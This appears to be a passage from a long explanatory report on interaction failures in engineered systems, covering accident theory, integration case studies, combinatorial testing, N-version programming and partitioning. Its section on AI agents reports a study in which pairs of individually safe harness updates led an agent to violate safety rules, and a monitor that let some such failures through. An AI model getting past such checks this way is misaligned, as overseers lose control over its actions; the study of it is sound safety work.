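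Establishing which parts worked as specified is harder here than in the other cases. An engineer can test on a bench whether a protective device disconnects its generator at the right voltage. The panel learned from manufacturers that many small solar installations disconnected because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* adds that such installations can be exposed to high voltage even while the main transmission lines are within their limits. A device that disconnects under those conditions correctly protects its owner's equipment but makes the situation worse for everyone else on the grid. However, the gaps in voltage control were themselves shortcomings.

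The failed assumption was that enough generators would stay connected and hold the voltage down if any one of them dropped out. Operators could not have tested this on the live grid without risking a blackout. They could have simulated it, but only with accurate settings for very large numbers of devices they did not own. ENTSO-E recommends better monitoring and closer data exchange, and says the solutions are already technically available. It also calls the event the first of its kind, so it is doubtful that anyone would have simulated the right sequence in advance.

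### Are such accidents inevitable?

Of the four cases, the blackout best supports Perrow's argument. The grid collapsed within a minute and a half, and the equipment belonged to many different owners. The other three support him less, because in each of them somebody on the project already knew the missing fact: the false signals from the legs, the flight path of Ariane 5, or the new low-speed settings of MCAS. Investigators could also name a practical check that might have revealed the danger. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* calls its diagnosis very similar to Perrow's, but it traces such failures to ignorance of a system's requirements, behaviours and interactions, and engineers can sometimes reduce that ignorance.

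Perrow could answer that hindsight makes the right check easy to pick out. A rocket can be lost even when reviews catch nearly all potential failures, and the Ariane board itself remarked that the project's reviews had dealt successfully with thousands of them.

The best-known reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, officers give orders down a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can halt landings. Crews train constantly, and several people watch the same operation. If the Berkeley group is right, an organisation can switch between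 centralised and decentralised control, which Perrow thought impossible. Their work became known as high-reliability theory, and it is now cited more often than Perrow's in writing on health care, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019).

Carrier crews get good at landing aircraft by doing it thousands of times. Ariane 5 was on its first flight and Mars Polar Lander had one landing to attempt, so neither team could learn that way.

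Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in 1993 using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group, since the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war or detonation. In the archives he found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. But close calls are ambiguous evidence, because they show that the interactions Perrow describes occur, yet each one ended without a war, and the Berkeley group could partly credit the organisation for that.

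Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected in 1999 that Perrow had never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough for anyone to measure them. For example, Perrow put power grids among the systems with mostly linear interactions, yet the Iberian blackout had a combination of causes that took experts almost a year to untangle. He may have misplaced grids in 1984, or they may have become more complex since. Without a measure, his supporters can reclassify any industry as complex and tightly coupled after it has an accident. Hopkins also argued that the theory covers only a small share of accidents, and that poor management was a simpler explanation even for Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open in a similar way at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

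Quantitative tests of Perrow's theory are rare. In 2001, Frederick Wolf published one that scored a few dozen American oil refineries for complexity and compared the scores with their records of hazardous releases. The more complex refineries had more releases, as the theory predicts. But a complex refinery also tends to have more pumps, valves and pipes, so it would leak more often even if its parts never interacted in a surprising way. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare refineries that have similar amounts of equipment connected in different ways.

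Leveson and three colleagues criticised both schools in 2009 for confusing reliability with safety. They thought Perrow was too pessimistic because he saw protection mainly as adding backups, when engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. They considered the Berkeley group too optimistic because the systems it studied were well understood and had more slack than the systems Perrow's theory covers. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a pilot's mistake. The sailor who halts a carrier landing also provides slack, making the carrier less reliable at landing aircraft on schedule but safer for the pilots.

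## Why do large engineering projects find failures only at integration?

In most projects, engineers discover clashes between components on the ground, where nobody gets hurt, but often only when the components are finished and somebody tries to join them. This is partly because of the order in which engineers work. They divide the system into components, write down how the components will connect, and give each one to a team. Each team builds its component and tests it alone before engineers join the components and test the whole system.

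When a team tests its component, the neighbouring components usually don't exist yet, so the team builds stand-ins that behave the way it expects the real ones to. If those expectations are wrong, the stand-ins are wrong in the same way, and the component still passes its tests.

Suppose the water heater described earlier has to handle a broken temperature probe. The sensor team designs the sensor to repeat its last good reading if the probe breaks. The controller team expects a broken sensor to stop sending readings, so it programs the controller to cut the heat when the readings stop. The sensor team unplugs a probe, sees the last reading repeated, and passes the sensor. The controller team writes a program that sends readings and then stops, sees the heat go off, and passes the controller. If the probe in the assembled heater breaks when the water is at 60 °C, the controller keeps receiving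 a reading of 60 and leaves the heat on.

More testing by either team would not reveal this problem, because neither team has the other's component. An integration test is the first chance to see it, and only if somebody thinks to unplug the probe. A conversation in the first week would have settled the question, but by integration the repair is expensive because at least one team has to change a finished component and test it again.

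### Errors found late on Voyager and Galileo

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993) studied software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She examined the 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in the project's working methods that made the mistake more likely.

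About half of the faults were behavioural, meaning that the software performed a required function incorrectly (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo). The rest fell into three groups:

- **Operating faults**, in which the software left out something it needed to do, often a check that incoming data were reasonable.
- **Conditional faults**, nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit.
- **Interface faults**, in which the software interacted incorrectly with another component.

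Interface faults in this narrow sense were therefore a minority on Voyager. Lutz found that they came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, rather than from misunderstandings within a team. Most commonly, nobody had adequately identified or understood the interface. Some hardware behaviour was undocumented, so programmers relied on false assumptions about it.

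The other faults arose mainly because people had misunderstood the requirements. In nearly half of the errors of this type, a requirement was missing, so comparing the program with its specification could not reveal the omission.

Most of these errors are probably not interaction failures in the strict sense, since the software either broke its specification or followed a faulty one. But the distinction is not sharp, because a missing check on incoming data does no harm until another component sends something unreasonable. Tests with only sensible inputs would miss it.

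Better initial requirements would have prevented some of these failures, but perhaps not all. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue that engineers who build spacecraft and similar systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. If so, no team could have written a complete specification before work began.

Lutz's sample contains only errors that went undetected until integration, so it doesn't measure what share of all errors go undetected that long. The data do show that integration tests caught dangerous errors that component tests had missed, before the software went into service.

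### Working packages with conflicting assumptions

Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe in *Architectural Mismatch* how they built Aesop, a system that generates tools for designing software, at Carnegie Mellon University. They assembled its foundations from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, and two mechanisms that let programs communicate. Engineers might expect this kind of reuse to make their work easier, because the components have already worked elsewhere.

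The team carefully chose four packages that had each worked in several earlier projects, ran on the team's computers and operating system, and could be built with the same compilers. They had the source code for all four. They estimated that joining the packages would take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. Even then the result was slow. At first, saving a diagram with about 20 objects took several minutes.

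The packages had seemed to run without trouble in initial tests. One of the worst problems concerned which package controlled the program. Three of the four contained an event loop, which is code that waits for an event and then calls the part of the program that handles it. A package with an event loop works well if the rest of the program waits to be called. In Aesop, the graphical toolkit and one of the communication packages had incompatible event loops in the same program. The team had to work out how the toolkit's loop worked and rewrite it to check for the other package's events. They could not adapt the third loop in the time they had.

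The database caused a different problem because it was designed for programs that work independently. If two programs needed the same data at once, it blocked one until the other had finished. This is a sensible way to protect independent programs, but Aesop's programs delegated work to each other. One could hold the data while waiting for another to complete a task that required the same data, and neither could continue. The team built its own system for managing access on top of the database, although the database already had one.

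These are pure interaction failures, because each package worked as advertised. Nobody had written down the conflicting assumptions. Garlan and his colleagues argue that better documentation would not have been enough, since programmers had no established vocabulary for such assumptions. A manual might list every function in a package without mentioning that the package is designed to control the program's execution. In a later article, Garlan and colleagues still considered mismatched assumptions an important concern, despite dramatic changes in software since 1995.

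The fivefold overrun is weaker evidence than the team's description of the clashes. The overrun is measured against the team's own estimate, which may have been too low, and some of the work would have been needed even with compatible packages. The team also considered whether they were poor system builders, but suspected that others who had tried similar work would recognise their problems.

### The Airbus A380's wiring

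Garlan and his colleagues could at least examine all the parts in one place, but the parts of the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, were spread across Europe. According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), Airbus planned to build noses in France, fuselages in Germany, wings in Britain and tails in Spain. Noël Forgeard, then head of Airbus, tried to get engineers in all the countries to use a single design system, Catia 5.

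In 2006, engineers found that wiring designed in Hamburg would not fit into the Airbus A380 on the assembly line in Toulouse. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* reports that experts blamed the Hamburg site for not installing the latest 3D design software, which Toulouse already used. The Los Angeles Times also reported in *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* that Hamburg's engineers had used older versions of the software.

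The design software was an interface, although it would not appear on any drawing of the aircraft. A wire that one designer routes correctly through her model of the fuselage will not fit if a colleague's model has a different shape. Each site can check its work thoroughly against its own model and still miss the mismatch. Even a perfect written specification of the electrical connections would not help, because nobody has made a false assumption about how the wiring should work.

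In June 2006, Airbus's parent company, EADS, announced a delay to the A380 that DW put at a year or more. That October, EADS delayed deliveries by another year on average and did not expect to reach its production rate of four aircraft a month until 2010, according to DW's *Overruns Force Re-Think*. The Los Angeles Times, in *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*, put the total cost of the delays at more than $6 billion. AviationPros gives a similar figure, about 5 billion euros in lost profits.

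Even after correcting the design, Airbus had to repair the aircraft it had already assembled. According to CNN Money's *Big plane, big problems* (2007), after Airbus had solved the problems with the first jet, another 20 still had to fly from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers ripped out the ill-fitting wiring and replaced it by hand. Airbus expected to continue this way until the end of 2008, when new software would let engineers at the two sites work together.

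The software explanation comes from press reports and outside experts, and it may be incomplete. Some analysts suspected that cultural differences and the way Airbus had divided the work also contributed. Christian Streiff, who briefly ran the company in 2006, traced the outdated software partly to Airbus's incomplete merger of four national businesses. If he was right, giving everyone the same program would have removed this clash without fixing the incomplete merger that helped cause it.

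### Starliner's segmented tests

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital flight in December 2019 without a crew. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, it was supposed to perform a series of manoeuvres at set times. Starliner had copied the time from the rocket's clock, but NASA explained after a joint review with Boeing that a coding error made it do so before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. Starliner's clock was wrong by 11 hours, so the capsule failed to make the right manoeuvres and could not dock with the station.

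The faulty clock prompted engineers to examine the software for the rest of the flight while Starliner was still in orbit, which they might not have done otherwise. They found an error in how it controlled the thruster valves on the service module, a section that the capsule discards before returning to Earth. The error could have caused a collision in space, according to *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*. Engineers corrected the software before the two sections separated.

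Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* attributes Boeing's failure to detect the wrong time to its practice of testing the mission in small chunks. Boeing had not run one continuous test from launch to docking. Members of NASA's safety advisory panel were surprised to learn this and thought a full test with the rocket could have caught the problems, though Boeing defended its ground testing.

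Testing a mission in segments lets engineers repeat short tests many times and find the cause of a failure more easily, but it also creates interfaces between the segments. Everything that one segment passes to the next, including the time on the clock, has to be right. A test that starts just after separation needs an initial time. If the testers supply the correct one, the capsule performs its manoeuvres perfectly, but the test doesn't check whether the launch segment would have produced that time.

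NASA described both software problems as coding errors, so they are closer to component faults than to interaction failures. They are still relevant because the clock error had no visible effect until a later segment used the time. A project that tests segments only separately can miss ordinary mistakes as well as conflicts between components that each work correctly.

The review team first listed 61 corrective actions for the software, including better code reviews and end-to-end tests on simulators similar enough to the real flight system to expose problems. SpaceNews reports that the team later added 19 recommendations about radio interference, which had made it hard for controllers to command the capsule. NASA classified the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004. It also agreed to re-examine every hazard related to the interfaces between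 Starliner's systems.

NASA declared Starliner's later flight with astronauts a Type A mishap. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems among the causes. A full test of the software in 2019 would not have addressed all of these.

### How often does integration fail?

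These three projects are well documented because they went wrong. If Aesop had taken six months, Garlan and his colleagues would have had no reason to write about mismatched assumptions. Newspapers investigated the aircraft wiring because it did not fit, and NASA convened a review team because the docking had problems. Mars Polar Lander and the 737 MAX are also well documented because they went wrong. A hundred more such cases would not show how often integration fails, because they would leave out the projects that integrated smoothly.

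Chip-making offers something closer to a base rate. Engineers design a chip as a collection of blocks and check the design extensively before manufacture, mainly by simulation. If the first manufactured version is good enough for production, the project has achieved first-silicon success. Otherwise, the engineers correct the design and pay for another version, called a respin. Since 2007, the Wilson Research Group has run a recurring survey of such projects, sponsored by Siemens, which sells chip-verification software.

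Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (September 2026) reports that only 5% of participants working on conventional chips had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. In *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, Siemens gave 24% for 2022 and about 30% for the previous two decades. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low figures, since participants in 2026 said that verification took an average of 49% of project time.

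The size of the decline is uncertain. Siemens surveyed 320 people on conventional chip projects in 2026, so 5% is about 16 people. In a random sample of that size, chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 14.4% to 5%, but a change in the mix of projects could. Participation was particularly strong among teams designing processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex chips.

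Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. In *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), Siemens says that in 2024 it stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a company that supplies survey participants, and it warns against treating the results before and after the change as equivalent. But its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 survey drew its sample from industry lists. Whichever account is right, the fall from 24% to 14% could partly reflect a change in who answered.

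A respin is also not necessarily a failure. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, an article on the 2024 results, reports that some large chipmakers plan and budget for as many as four respins. It also quotes an executive at Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, who attributed 70% of respins to design errors caused by specification changes. Some respins have nothing to do with how digital blocks interact. In 2022, problems with analog circuits led to respins for nearly half of the smallest designs.

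In *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Siemens nevertheless argues that the hardest failures increasingly arise where separately verified assumptions meet. This would fit the experience with Aesop. But Siemens has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and it acknowledges that the survey does not establish what caused the decline. The survey's categories include logic errors, firmware, power and timing, and a logic error can lie inside one block or between two.

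Estimating a rate of interaction failure from such a survey would require knowing how many of the rejected chips consisted entirely of blocks that had passed their own checks. Even then, the rate may not apply to other industries, because a chip company that has budgeted for four respins uses its first manufactured chip partly as an integration test.

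## How many interactions would have to be checked?

A chip company can correct a clash and manufacture another version, but a team with only one attempt would want to check every possible interaction beforehand. A design with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. For 1,000 components, that makes 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 groups of three. An engineer who spent an hour on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 250 years for the pairs and 83,000 years for the groups of three.

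Skipping the checks would be risky even if harmful interactions were rare. Suppose each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful interaction, independently of the other pairs. The design would have five on average, and the chance that it has none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^499,500 ≈ 0.7%.

Now suppose each component interacts with only six others. That leaves 1,000 × 6/2 = 3,000 pairs to check, and the chance of no harmful interaction rises to about 97%. One engineer could check all 3,000 in a year and a half.

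The number of connections therefore matters more than the number of components. If the design doubles to 2,000 components and each still affects six others, the chance of no harmful interaction falls only from 97% to 94%. If every component can affect every other, the chance falls from 0.7% to about 2 in a billion.

The count must also include connections that are missing from the design drawings. A single power supply or data line shared by all 1,000 components can put all 499,500 pairs back in the count, which is one reason engineers use partitioning. The result also depends heavily on the 1 in 100,000 figure, which is invented. At 1 in 10 million, even the fully connected design would have a 95% chance of no harmful interaction.

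### How many conditions have to coincide?

Checking would be easier if real failures rarely needed more than a few components or conditions to coincide. The order of an interaction is the smallest number of these that can together trigger the failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the order is two.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each of 329 reported errors in a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. It compared the results with earlier studies of medical-device recalls, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) added data on network-security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which researchers had planted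 errors. The table gives the percentage of failures that required at most the stated number of conditions.

| Conditions | NASA data system | Medical devices | Browser | Server | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 | 93 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 | 98 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 89 |
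| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions. NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, still says in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors.

The records are incomplete, though. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary, so the researchers may have counted too many. More seriously, error reports include only failures that somebody has triggered. If a failure needs six independent conditions, each present in one run out of ten, it occurs about once in a million runs and may never reach a database.

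A failure's order is the number of conditions needed to trigger it, not the number of components involved. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of the first Ariane 5 as order one, because the only operating condition it needed was a higher horizontal speed than Ariane 4's. The accident still involved two guidance units, a shutdown rule and the main computer. A tester can easily trigger a low-order failure once the right parts are joined, but checking one part alone might not find it.

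### Testing many combinations at once

A single test of a system with many settings exercises many combinations at the same time. Suppose a device has three switches. There are eight ways to set them, but four tests are enough to try every combination of every two switches:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
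| 4 | on | on | off |

A covering array is a table of tests in which any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. The number of tests it saves grows quickly with the number of settings. Kuhn and colleagues give an array that covers every combination of any three out of ten on-off settings in 13 tests, whereas testing every possible combination of all ten would take 1,024. Each test covers one combination for each of the 120 groups of three settings, and each group has eight combinations, so any such array needs at least eight tests.

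Fourteen tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 components. In the first test, every component is off. Across the other 13, each component is on exactly seven times, in a different pattern from every other component. There are 1,716 such patterns, enough for each component to have its own. Any two components are both off in the first test, and both on in at least one other test because 7 + 7 is more than 13. Since their patterns differ but contain the same number of "on" settings, each is also on at least once while the other is off.

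But these are integration tests, so someone must first build and join all 1,000 components. The number of tests also grows steeply with the order and with the number of values per setting. For n settings with v values each, covering all combinations of t settings takes a number of tests roughly proportional to vᵗ log n. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that, for 20 settings with ten values each, covering all combinations of four settings could take about 20,000 tests.

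Testers also need to know the correct result for each test. A crash is easy to recognise, but if the program returns a plausible number, somebody has to work out what the number should have been. If nobody has written down the requirement, as with call blocking and voice mail, a test can cover the faulty combination and still pass.

### Why new kinds of system may differ

The orders may be low because most decisions in ordinary programs depend on only a few variables. Kuhn and colleagues report an analysis of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software. About 74% depended on one variable and 99% on four or fewer, although one depended on 19. A system whose decisions depend on many more variables could have failures of much higher order. A language model's output, for example, can depend on every word in its input.

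Failures that build up from small contributions can also have a high order. If a shared circuit can power ten heaters but not eleven, it fails only when all eleven are on, so the order is eleven. Testing the heaters in groups of six would miss this failure, but an engineer could easily find it by adding up the loads.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. For Mars Polar Lander, an array that listed only "sensor on" and "sensor off" would have missed the suspected failure, which needed a signal that came and went. Quantities such as temperature are also difficult, because testers have to group their values into a few ranges and assume the system treats every value in a range alike.

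### Updates to AI agents

The older failure records contain little about AI agents because agents are so new. The software around an agent's language model, called a harness, supplies its memory, instructions and tools. Some agents now update their own harnesses from experience. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested whether updates that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. In their example, one update adds Bob to the people who may use a list of bank accounts, and another adds an account to the list. Bob can now use the new account, which neither update alone would have allowed.

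Each trial combined a user's request with two updates to different parts of the harness. The researchers ran the agent without the updates, with each one alone, and with both. A trial was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and could still do the task with each update alone. If the agent then violated a safety rule with both updates, the researchers inspected its actions for evidence that the combination caused the violation.

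| Benchmark | Trials | Eligible | Unsafe together | Share of eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The rates differ largely because the researchers built the trials differently. On AgentDojo, they used 60 variants of one banking request and only 11 updates, and every trial included the same tool update, so the 22 failures are far from independent. Agent-SafetyBench left so few eligible trials that, even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Agent Security Bench covered 47 tasks in fields from medicine to aerospace, so many of its trials paired updates with a request that gave them little reason to interact. The researchers had also screened those updates on other tasks, which partly explains why 91% of the trials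 were eligible.

Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed agents. They used only one language model, Qwen3-32B. A more capable model might notice that a combination is dangerous, or it might be quicker to use a new tool.

They also tested groups of three updates, and counted a failure only if the agent had been safe without updates, with each update alone and with every pair. 15 of 138 eligible triples failed on AgentDojo, and 3 of 578 failed on Agent Security Bench. Checking every pair would have missed all 18 failures. Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible triples, too few to analyse.

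These results don't yet contradict the older pattern. AgentDojo produced 22 failures of order two and 15 of order three, about the same ratio as in the Apache reports, where 28% of failures needed exactly two conditions and 19% exactly three. But the experiment divided the harness into only three parts (memory, instructions and tools), so it could not have found an interaction between more than three.

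Even an agent with three parts requires a lot of checking because it keeps changing. If each part has 100 stored items, items from two or three different parts can be combined in 1,030,000 ways, and one new item adds another 10,200. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of likely interactions and checks only those that come up as the agent runs. It let through 2 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo and 1 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench. A language model helps select the interactions on the map, so the monitor, like Spera's check of combined capabilities, can miss an interaction that nobody has listed.

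### Do mistakes occur independently?

The counting example assumed that each pair of components fails independently of the others. Engineers once made a similar assumption about N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Some engineers also hoped to avoid working out the right answer for every test by assuming that two versions were correct if they agreed.

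In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program passed 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

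Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable gave the right output 99% of the time. If two programs fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same input is the product of their failure rates. On that basis, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). They actually did so on 1,255, including two on which eight failed at once.

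About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. It could do this by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped them correct.

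The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) found the same pattern when they gave the specification to AI coding agents. They admitted 48 versions to the study, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to ambiguous parts of the specification as well as to hard ones.

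Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed 387 times and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. If the versions had failed independently, however, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure.

AI systems that check each other's work may share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are tempting, or that the answer key contains errors. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the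 problem.

None of these experiments joined different components, so they don't measure how harmful interactions cluster in a design. If the interactions do cluster, the counting example's 0.7% chance of having none could be much too low. For example, if each misunderstanding affects 100 pairs, harmful interactions come in groups of 100. With the same average of five per design, only about one design in 20 has any, so the chance of none is about 95%.

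A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 1% of the harmful interactions. If they miss them independently, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first one misses, 1 in 200 gets past both, which is 50 times as many.

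## How can harmful interactions be prevented or found before the parts are joined?

Engineers don't have to check every pair of components if they can stop most pairs from affecting each other. Older airliners did this with separate computers for each function. Rushby explains that the autopilot and the flight management system only exchanged messages, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data but could not stop the flight management system from calculating or communicating.

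Separate computers are expensive, so modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and networks. A fault in one function could reach others through the shared equipment. Engineers use partitioning to make each function behave as if it still had its own computer and network.

### Keeping functions apart on a shared computer

A faulty program might write into another program's memory, take so much processor time that the other never runs, or transmit constantly so that no other computer can use the network. A separation kernel, a small operating system built for partitioning, gives each program its own area of memory and stops any program from monopolising the processor. On the network, extra devices between each computer and the shared line limit when or how often that computer can transmit. The limits have to be enforced from outside the program, because a program that has failed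 may not enforce its own. The devices can fail too, which makes these networks hard to design.

Partitioning addresses the first of Rushby's two classes, in which components affect each other along a path nobody anticipated. The designers list which programs may communicate, and the kernel and network block all other communication. On a modern aircraft this list takes up many megabytes, and a mistake in it could open an unintended path.

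Partitioning also preserves earlier guarantees when engineers add a component. Suppose they have proved that the autopilot responds to every reading within 50 milliseconds, and then add a program to the same computer to record fuel use. Without partitioning, the new program could slow the autopilot down or overwrite its data, so the proof might no longer apply. Partitioning keeps the autopilot's memory, processor time and inputs the same, so the proof still holds. It also reduces the number of new checks. In the earlier example of 1,000 components, adding one more would create 1,000 new pairs to check, but under partitioning engineers need to check only the new component's permitted connections.

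Designers still have to check interactions that use permitted paths. Rushby's example is a computer that holds secret files and releases edited versions to people without clearance. Partitioning can ensure that every file goes through the program that removes the secrets, but it can't ensure that the program removes all of them. Partitioning also would not have protected Carol from Alice's forwarded call in Zave's example, because the call used only permitted paths.

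### A helicopter under attack

A hostile program is a harder test of partitioning than a faulty one, because its author is looking for gaps. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran such a test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), mainly using Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report that a "red team" of professional hackers broke into the original helicopter within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the hackers could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

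Boeing's engineers then partitioned the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer. The partitions ran on seL4, a kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. The engineers rewrote much of the critical code in a language that rules out common memory errors, and left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own partition.

Researchers have proved, with a computer checking each step, that seL4's code does only what its specification allows. They have also proved that no component can gain more authority than the designers' policy gives it, or change data without permission. In a suitably configured system, a component also cannot read another's data without permission. The proofs do not cover timing channels, in which the time one program takes reveals information to another.

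In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher says HACMS researchers also proved system-wide security properties, including protection against messages from unauthorised senders. But no single proof connected the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the kernel proofs and the high-level analysis remained informal. The flight computer also ran a commercial operating system without such proofs. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer isolated the flight computer from the outside world.

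The red team had the source code, the finished programs and all the design documents. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the team attacked the revised helicopter for six weeks without success. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera partition, as if it had already broken in, and the team could not get out of the partition. Two further attacks took place in flight, with people on board. One used malicious camera software to try to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace, and the other used an infected USB device to try to spread a virus from the data recorder to the rest of the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

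The red team concluded that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack unusually well, and it found no failures of isolation in the verified components. DARPA (2025) says that nobody has successfully hacked the system since, but DARPA funded the work, and its claim doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried. The controlled tests are better evidence because the attackers knew the design and started from inside the aircraft.

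These tests still mainly covered the paths between partitions. The camera partition was allowed to send data to the mission management program, which had to check that data because an attacker could falsify it. The designers also assumed that an authorised operator may give any command, including one that destroys the helicopter. An attacker using a stolen operator identity could therefore cause a crash without violating any proved property. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another kind of attack, which threatens systems that rely on only the HACMS approach or only monitoring during flight.

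### Finding missing assumptions

Rushby's second class is unexpected behaviour on a known path. Contracts can rule out harmful behaviour of this kind, but only if engineers know which assumptions each component needs. Rushby shows how a model checker can help them find these assumptions before anyone builds the component, a process he calls assumption synthesis. A model checker is a program that searches a design's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated rule.

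Rushby's example is the pair of identical processors described earlier, in which a checker raises an alarm if their answers differ. In the model, the processors and the distributor that sends them their input can fail, but for simplicity the checker cannot. He adds a perfect processor that exists only in the analysis. The rule to prove is that whenever there is no alarm, the pair's answer matches the perfect processor's.

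Without assumptions, the proof fails and the model checker gives an example of the rule breaking. The engineer adds an assumption that excludes this example and runs the model checker again. Rushby needed four assumptions before the proof succeeded. To see why, suppose the processors square their input and the correct input is 3, so the answer should be 9.

| What is faulty | Processor A | Processor B | Missing assumption |
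|---|---|---|---|
| Both processors | receives 3, answers 4 | receives 3, answers 4 | Two faulty processors give different answers |
| Distributor | receives 2, answers 4 | receives −2, answers 4 | Two working processors with different inputs give different answers |
| Distributor and processor A | receives 3, answers 4 | receives 2, answers 4 | Processors with different inputs give different answers even if one or both are faulty |
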